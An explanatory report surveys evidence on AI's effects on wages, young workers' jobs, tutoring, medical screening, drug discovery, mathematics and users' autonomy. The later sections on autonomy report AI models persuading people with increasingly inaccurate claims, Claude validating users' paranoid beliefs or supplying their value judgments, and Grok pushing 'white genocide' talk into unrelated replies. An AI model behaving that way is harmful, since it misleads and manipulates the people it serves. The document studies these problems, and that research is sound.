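If AI makes workers more productive, their employers might pay them more or let them work less. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for these effects in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed for chatbot users and non-users since ChatGPT's launch.

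Researchers found that two years after the launch of AI chatbots, any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said chatbots saved them a lot of time.

The averages hid some signs of change. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. AI may have helped them qualify for better jobs, but ambitious people may also be quicker to try chatbots and to change jobs.

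AI also gave some workers new tasks. Quality checks, ethics and compliance made up about 35% of the new AI-related work. Many teachers mentioned detecting homework that AI had written, so a tool that saves students time can create work for teachers. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents became common at work. The method also compares users with non-users, so it would not detect a change that affected both groups equally, such as a fall in pay for all accountants.

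### Fewer jobs for young workers

More recent American data show no general loss of jobs, but they do show a problem for people starting out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the occupations most "exposed" to AI, where AI could do or speed up many of the tasks.

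Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from young people losing their jobs. Base pay has not changed in the same way.

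Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in the two groups of occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks after adjusting for how much education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But AI is probably part of the explanation, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

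*You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports from government records that early-career employment fell by 12% in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Early-career jobs in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers who encouraged chatbot use were not responsible. Danish employers may have been reacting to something else, or some may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which would make AI a cause even at companies that hadn't adopted it.

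The effect also depends on the kind of job. *AI in the Office and the Factory* (2025) used records of AI software developed in Brazil and found that AI reduced office employment, especially among young people who process data, but increased employment in production. A factory that uses AI for quality control may grow and need more workers.

Surveys of how much time AI saves at work leave out young people who can't find a job. If a senior lawyer saves five hours a week by giving AI the research that a junior colleague used to do, a survey would record the hours saved but not the junior position that the firm never advertised.

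### When work gets more intense

Some workers do more because AI makes it easy to start tasks. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months through observation and more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts, a writer at the university's business school, that employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and some ran several AI agents at once. They enjoyed the momentum, but looking back, many felt busier and less able to disconnect from work.

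This study covered only one company and had no similar company without AI for comparison, and people who work in technology may be unusually keen to experiment. A much larger dataset from He and colleagues shows a milder version of the same pattern. Developers were active on about one more day a month than before, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the productivity gain, so the gain did not come only from working longer.

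Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, studied American time diaries from 2004 to 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. One reason they give is that workers whose time has become more productive have more to gain by working, and another is that AI helps employers monitor workers. Most of this evidence predates ChatGPT and includes earlier kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether today's agents will have the same effect.

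### Who gets the time?

The office worker in the earlier example saves 1.4 hours a week. The technology doesn't determine whether she leaves early on Friday, her manager gives her another report to write, or her company charges its clients less.

In Denmark, employers seem to have gained most of the time that chatbots saved. About 85% of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they used that time for other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure time. Some of those tasks may have been more interesting, which would have benefited the workers too, but their hours and pay hardly changed.

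Suh and Oh found nearly the opposite in South Korea. Workers mainly spent the time they saved on leisure at work, and those who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. A clerk who finishes at three and reads the news until five has benefited from AI, even though her official hours and output are unchanged. Workers might not admit this to researchers, so surveys may underestimate how common it is.

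The owners of American companies may also be getting a larger share of the gains. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used records of nearly all US employers and estimated that output rose by 7% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs people to work with it, but showed no clear change where AI can work alone. They also found signs that AI had reduced workers' share of income. But the effects began in 2021, when the recovery from the pandemic was changing which industries grew, and that influence is hard to remove completely.

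When companies compete hard, customers can end up with the gains from AI. If AI cuts the time a tax adviser spends on a return from four hours to three, the adviser can keep the spare hour only until a rival lowers its fees. Jiang and colleagues found that AI lengthened working hours most in competitive markets, where workers have little power to keep what they gain.

People have more control over the time they save at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied household internet browsing and estimated that adopting generative AI substantially increased leisure browsing, while time spent on productive tasks online stayed the same. They infer that AI made those tasks more efficient and freed time for leisure. But because time spent on productive browsing didn't fall, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else. The data didn't include smartphones, as the UCLA Anderson Review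 points out, so some of the increase may be time that people used to spend on their phones.

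## Has AI improved learning, health and science as promised?

AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics. In a large Swedish trial, AI reduced radiologists' workload in breast screening without making the screening worse. Chatbots improved students' learning in some trials and harmed it in others. No drug designed with AI has full approval in the United States yet, and much faster progress in fields that depend on experiments is still a forecast.

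### A tutor for everyone

In "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman promised children "virtual tutors who can provide personalized instruction in any subject, in any language". Such instruction is now largely available, since anyone with an internet connection can ask a free chatbot to explain fractions. But parents pay a tutor so that their child will do better alone, in an exam or at work. The promise will be fulfilled if students who use AI know more when they have to work without it, including students whose parents could never have paid for a tutor.

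The World Bank tested an AI-assisted after-school English program for public school students in Edo State, Nigeria. About half of the first-year senior secondary students at nine schools volunteered, and the researchers chose participants at random from the volunteers. Over six weeks, participants attended twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab, where they used Microsoft Copilot with teachers guiding them. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports that their scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. A gain of that size would put an average student ahead of about 62% of those who didn't take part.

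BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported this gain as 1.5 to 2 years of schooling in six weeks. The conversion implies that a normal year raises scores by only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the figure reflects how little these students usually learn as much as it reflects the program's effect. It also doesn't mean that they covered two years of other subjects, such as biology. The participants got 18 extra hours of teacher-guided English, which would probably have produced some of the gain without a chatbot. This hardly matters to a government deciding whether to pay for the whole program, but a school that buys only the software might see a smaller gain.

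A Turkish experiment did separate the chatbot from the lessons. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high school students who were practicing math. One group used a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice instead of answers, and a third had only the usual resources, such as textbooks, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED gives the results:

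| Chatbot | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% more | About the same |

A company could truthfully advertise 127% more correct answers for a product that left students no better at math than a textbook did. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told FutureEd that students use AI "as an answer machine, not as a tool for learning". The students used GPT-4, now an old model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it might also leave an unmotivated student with even less to do. Sungu has since studied 193 Turkish teachers and suspects that some of them have a similar problem, because they let AI write their homework assignments and lesson plans with very little input.

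### Why the 2026 studies disagree

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a better result with an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test taken without AI right afterward, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. Cheating may explain some of this gap, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. When the students were tested again a week later, nobody broke the rules and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

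Most students asked ChatGPT to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them got much higher marks for their essays that day, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did no better than students who had never had AI. The students chose how to use it, so those who handed over the writing may already have cared less about the subject.

Time may explain why these undergraduates gained when the Turkish students didn't. They had to stay in the lab even if they finished early, and most worked for the full 35 minutes. With AI, they spent less of that time writing and more reading. Students doing homework can stop as soon as they've entered their answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of millions of interactions on a commercial math platform, suggests that many do. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned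 from them. The study was observational, but it accounted for how easily AI can answer each kind of problem and whether students were supervised, which makes other explanations less likely. It also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at math and reading with AI, then gave up sooner and did worse without it.

Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected, AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. Human tutoring averages 0.29. AI's result is respectable for something so much cheaper than a tutor, but many of the studies tested specially designed systems rather than the chatbots students normally use. In one physics trial, for example, a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than good interactive classes, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026).

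Trials have therefore shown that AI can teach, but not that it has made students in general better educated. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on AI tools for particular school science courses when used under ordinary conditions. It is also unclear whether AI helps the students who most need a tutor. *Verified, not generated* (2026) argues that when students must check the AI's explanations themselves, the strongest students should benefit most, because they are the most likely to notice a mistake.

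### Breast screening in Sweden

ScreenPoint Medical, which sells AI for reading breast scans, says its product contributed to a "12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers", according to Femtech Insider. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds, after a scan that looked normal, and they are more often fatal than cancers found at screening.

The 12% comes from MASAI, a trial in which Swedish researchers randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard practice. In the other, AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

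*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 cancers among 53,000 women. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. ScreenPoint's figure accurately describes the trial's result, but it is weak evidence that AI would prevent interval cancers in future screening.

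The results were clearer in a trial of breast cancer screening. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill, and nobody yet knows whether screening with AI will reduce deaths. But where radiologists are scarce, at least equally good results for much less work are a large benefit, and about 53,000 women have already had their scans read this way. A cancer charity, regional cancer centers and the Swedish government paid for the trial.

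### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, most people who visit a primary care clinic see a clinical officer, who has three years' training and often has no doctor to consult. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that OpenAI calls a "real-time safety net". An OpenAI model reads the officer's notes during each visit and shows a green light if all seems well, yellow for a minor concern or red for a serious one.

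In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda reported that an AI tool had reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% in a study of nearly 40,000 visits. Time magazine covered the study, according to Devex. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that those percentages may be too high, because the clinics' error rates were unusually high to begin with and the researchers measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way. The percentages also measure errors, which matter to patients mainly if they lead to worse health.

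A later trial measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers in 2025 and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the other patients.

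Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) mentions a 23% decrease in treatment failures and explains that it was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers. The adjustment is reasonable because the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to each group. One had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without. Before the adjustment, slightly more patients got worse in the AI group, but a reader who sees only the 23% will assume that fewer did.

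The tool did improve what clinical officers wrote down. Family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used AI. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed only a fifth of this advice in full and ignored almost a quarter of it, so some good advice didn't affect patients' care.

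The trial was too small to detect anything but a large benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to show whether AI could halve the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The tool could still help some patients without a trial this size detecting it. A clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri was about to send a baby home with a cold when a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show how often this happens, but the tool costs only about 4 cents per patient, so it wouldn't have to happen often to be worthwhile. Patients in the AI group also spent an average of 15 cents less on antibiotics.

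The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why a new molecule is not yet a treatment

AI can also help invent medicines by searching a vast number of possible molecules for one that should attach to a particular protein in the body. Such a molecule may still damage the liver or never reach the diseased organ. It may also attach to the protein as intended and do nothing for the patient, because the protein has little to do with the disease. Researchers have to test it in people, in stages, to find out. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists the stages, with typical success rates from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. The last column applies those rates to 100 drugs that enter phase 1.

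| Stage | People | Main question | Share that move on | Left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% | 70 |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | About 33% | 23 |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25–30% | 6 or 7 |

Drugs developed with AI have done better than others in phase 1 trials, but that advantage may not last, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). One possible reason is that AI helps more with chemistry than with understanding a disease. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe, but phase 2 trials also test whether the scientists chose the right protein to target. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug failed to get past an early trial.

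As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest is zasocitinib, Takeda's treatment for the skin disease psoriasis. In phase 3 trials, more than half of the patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks (AJMC, 2025). It also beat a competing drug already on the market (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

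If the FDA approves zasocitinib, people will disagree about whether to call it the first AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed rule for how much of the work AI must do before a drug counts as "AI-discovered", a label that matters to investors.

A drug from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, has a stronger claim to the label. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received the drug in what the company calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Phase 3 usually takes one to four years, so patients may not know until 2030 or later whether they can get it.

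### What AI has done in mathematics

Dario Amodei calls the rapid progress he predicts in biology the "compressed 21st century". The promise will come true if researchers make important discoveries years earlier than they otherwise would have, and those discoveries turn out to be correct. This has already happened in mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 proved several major results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

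One of these results is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to predict how water and air flow. Mathematicians didn't know whether the equations always give sensible answers. For all they knew, the equations could predict that water which starts off moving smoothly in a tank would concentrate its motion in a smaller and smaller space until, at some point in the tank, it was moving infinitely fast. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

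On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, in the equations of fluid motion, a fluid's speed can become infinite if a smooth outside force acts on it. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI, proved that this can happen even without an outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing real fluids in some extreme cases.

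Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects who deserves the credit, and perhaps how much the agents did alone, but not whether the proof is right, because a computer has checked it.

### Why other sciences are slower

Software can check every step of a proof, so an agent that tries a thousand bad ideas wastes only computing time. But nobody can check by computer whether a drug cures people. The researchers in Kenya had to wait two weeks to find out whether each patient had recovered, and those in Sweden about two years for interval cancers to appear, and running 10,000 agents would not have shortened either wait.

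Bilodeau writes that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. If AI reduced three years of laboratory work to a few weeks, patients would still wait about 12 years. AI might help more by choosing better drugs to test. If half of the drugs in phase 2 moved on to phase 3 instead of a third, about nine or ten out of every 100 would get through phase 3 instead of six or seven, even if trials went no faster. That would be a large benefit, but too few AI drugs have got that far to know whether it is happening.

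The mathematical results also have to become useful. Engineers designed airplanes with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations before anyone knew whether the exact solutions could break down. The proof answers a deep question, and mathematicians may find other uses for its methods, but it doesn't by itself make flights safer or weather forecasts more accurate.

### More papers, but how much more knowledge?

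Scientists are writing more papers. Many post them on arXiv, a free website, before other experts have formally reviewed them. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), it described the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Its moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

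Submissions to the preprint server still rose after it capped how many papers each author could submit, reaching 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). Much of the growth may come from many people who each submit one or two papers, rather than a few who submit many. Coauthors can also get around the cap by taking turns submitting.

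Some of the extra papers may be sound research by people who used to struggle to write in English, and even a narrow paper can save another scientist from repeating an experiment. But the moderators' complaint suggests that the number of papers has grown faster than the amount of knowledge in them, much as programmers using AI have written far more code than they have released. Researchers could measure this by taking random samples of papers from before and after AI became common and counting how many had results that other scientists could reproduce.

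The limit applies regardless of quality. Someone can post two insubstantial papers at once, but a mathematician whose AI agents prove three important theorems in a month has to hold one back or ask a coauthor to submit it.

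## Does access to AI give people more control over their lives?

Claims that AI empowers people are about those who use it, whereas a patient can benefit from better breast screening without using the software that read her scan. For example, Microsoft writes in its *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) that "our own agency expands" as AI agents take on the execution of work. Its survey found that 58% of AI users worldwide say they are producing work they couldn't have created a year ago, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). This result is users' own account of their output, which can increase greatly even if they make fewer decisions.

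It is easier to test the claim as four separate questions:

1. Can people get the tool?
2. Can they do more with it?
3. Do their choices remain their own?
4. Can they leave it, or contest what it decides?

Access to AI doesn't necessarily give people more control over their lives. Suppose a city gives every resident a free AI assistant, and a woman uses hers to look for a job. If every other applicant also sends a polished letter, she may get no more interviews than before. She may give up on training as a nurse because the assistant keeps suggesting office work. And if an employer's software rejects her, she may never find out why.

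### The price of access

The price of using AI is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

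The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by MIT researchers, had earlier estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected that investors are letting AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall may be a subsidy that could end.

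These prices are for a fixed level of ability, not for the best model on sale. A person can now have a letter from the tax office translated for almost nothing, because older models were already good enough for that. The low prices help less when someone is competing against a company that uses the newest model.

People can also download some models and run them without the developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each one with the first closed model to reach the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, suggests that such figures may understate the lag. It found that downloadable models were 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on tests whose questions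 weren't public.

Few people could run the best of these models at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even stored at half a byte each, they would take up about 550 gigabytes of memory, many times what a normal laptop has. Most people who use a model this size will still depend on someone else's data center, though they can choose the provider.

### Who uses AI

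TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. About 2% of American households pay for an AI subscription, according to bank card data in Illingworth's *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (2026). Most users therefore seem to rely on free versions or access through work or school.

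Income still makes a big difference to who uses AI. In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 40.2% of people in households making under $25,000 said that someone at home had recently used AI, compared with 76.7% in households making $150,000 or more (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI*, 2026). Some of that gap comes from office jobs that involve AI. The gap may pass to the next generation, because *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that richer parents also encourage their teenagers to use AI more.

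The gap between countries is similar in size. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the Global North, which is mostly rich countries, with the Global South:

| Share of people who | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

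Roughly 31% of internet users in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South. Getting everyone online might therefore close a good part of the gap in AI use, but not all of it.

By the second quarter of 2026, AI use had risen to 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but people in the North have remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South since at least the first half of 2025.

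Microsoft estimates these shares from data sent by devices that run its software, then adjusts for phones and other systems, as Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. The estimates are probably least reliable where most people own only a phone. They also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one every day.

Language also affects how much people use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for models to learn from, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. In Japan, use grew quickly as models got better at Japanese, though new government policies came into effect over the same period.

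### What people can do that they couldn't before

The most striking evidence comes from people with disabilities. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a man whose speech had become unintelligible because of ALS. Surgeons placed electrodes in his brain, and software trained on the signals turned his attempts to speak into words and read them aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice. The system got about 97% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, and he used it for more than 248 hours of conversation over eight months. He could again choose what to say and to whom. But he was one patient, and few people can have that surgery.

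Everyday tools have a weaker record. Ricardo Gonzalez and colleagues had 16 blind and partially sighted people keep a diary for two weeks while using an app that described their surroundings. On average, participants rated their satisfaction with the descriptions 2.8 out of 5. The study predates today's much better models, so somebody should repeat it, preferably counting the tasks people manage alone instead of asking for ratings.

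For people working in a second language, the best evidence is about scientists. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that researchers posted more papers after they seemed to start writing with AI. The increase was 43–89%, depending on the website, for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24–46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. A researcher in Seoul who no longer needs an expensive translator benefits from AI. But scientists with more to publish may also be quicker to adopt it, which could explain some of the increase.

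Non-native English writers can also be harmed by other people's use of AI. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native speakers through seven programs meant to detect AI writing. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Newer detectors may do better, but a student whose work is flagged needs a way to contest the result.

AI advice has had mixed results for small businesses. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave an AI mentor on WhatsApp to a random half of 640 business owners in Kenya, then measured revenue and profit over several months. On average, the mentor made no difference. Owners who were doing well before the trial improved by roughly 15–20%, while those who were struggling did about 8–10% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, so the researchers suspect that they differed in which advice they followed. For example,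 a struggling baker might cut her prices on the mentor's advice even though she is barely covering the cost of flour.

In this trial, equal access widened a gap. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* says that countries also differ sharply in how well they turn access into productivity and better public services. In the Census survey, only 4.5% of people said they had used AI instead of hiring someone, so not many Americans were yet using it in place of a professional they couldn't afford.

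### Can a chatbot change your mind?

Chatbots can persuade people, and sometimes this helps them without reducing their autonomy, as when someone drops a false belief after hearing good evidence. In a 2024 experiment in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and judged almost all of them true.

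In the largest study of political persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and instructing it to use certain tactics made it up to 27% more effective. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. Users may therefore think they have weighed the facts when some of what they weighed was false.

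These participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do by choice. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults used chatbots for that purpose.

People may also absorb a model's opinions while using it for something else. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant set to favor one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their views in a later survey had shifted toward it. This kind of influence is closer to a loss of autonomy than open debate is, because people who ask for help with their writing don't expect to be persuaded.

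### Relying on a chatbot

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

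OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it that came at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

Anthropic has studied a broader problem, which is users handing over their judgment. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers had an AI model rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their life:

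| What Claude might distort | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| The user's view of reality | Confirming that strangers are plotting against the user | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| The user's value judgments | Declaring that a partner is a bad person | About 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | Writing a breakup message that the user sends word for word | About 1 in 6,000 |

The researchers counted a conversation as a case if it had severe potential to disempower the user. They usually couldn't see what people did next, so they usually couldn't confirm that anyone had been disempowered. It is also hard to distinguish disempowerment from help. If someone with little English sends a landlord a letter exactly as Claude wrote it, Claude may have helped them make themselves heard. Sharma and colleagues were concerned about personal messages in which the model supplied the values as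 well as the words.

The rates are low, but they apply to conversations rather than people. If cases were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one severe distortion of reality. The cases are almost certainly spread unevenly, since rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. A few users in a crisis may account for many of the cases, while a programmer might never have one.

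Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, and users rated them higher than other conversations. The higher ratings complicate Meta's argument that wide adoption will show that agents serve their users, because people can like an assistant that does their thinking for them. They also give companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem, although Anthropic published these results itself.

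### Losing skills

A person who can no longer do something without AI has become more dependent on whoever supplies it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centers that introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas, which can turn into bowel cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

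This 2025 study wasn't a randomized trial, and the doctors' skills may not be the only thing that changed. The centers performed far more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. That suggests the patients or working conditions had changed too.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how using AI affects learning in an experiment published by Anthropic in 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming tool they had never used. The half who could use AI weren't clearly faster at the tasks, and they averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterward, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code.

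Losing a skill isn't always bad. Few people regret being slower at long division than earlier generations were, for example. The loss matters more when the tool may be unavailable or when the person is supposed to catch its mistakes. A doctor who misses more adenomas when working without AI is also less likely to catch the ones an AI system misses.

### Many users, few owners

Even if AI benefits every user, a few companies may control what they all use. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models. New competitors need enormous sums. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Most countries would struggle to build their own alternative. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest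 data center, which belongs to SpaceX.

The danger is that one decision can affect everyone who uses a model at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. That change was obvious, but a subtler one, like the slant in Jakesch's writing assistant, could influence far more people if they all used the same few models.

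Companies can also take a product away. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to it had no right to keep it and no copy of their own. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, but it retired the model again in February 2026.

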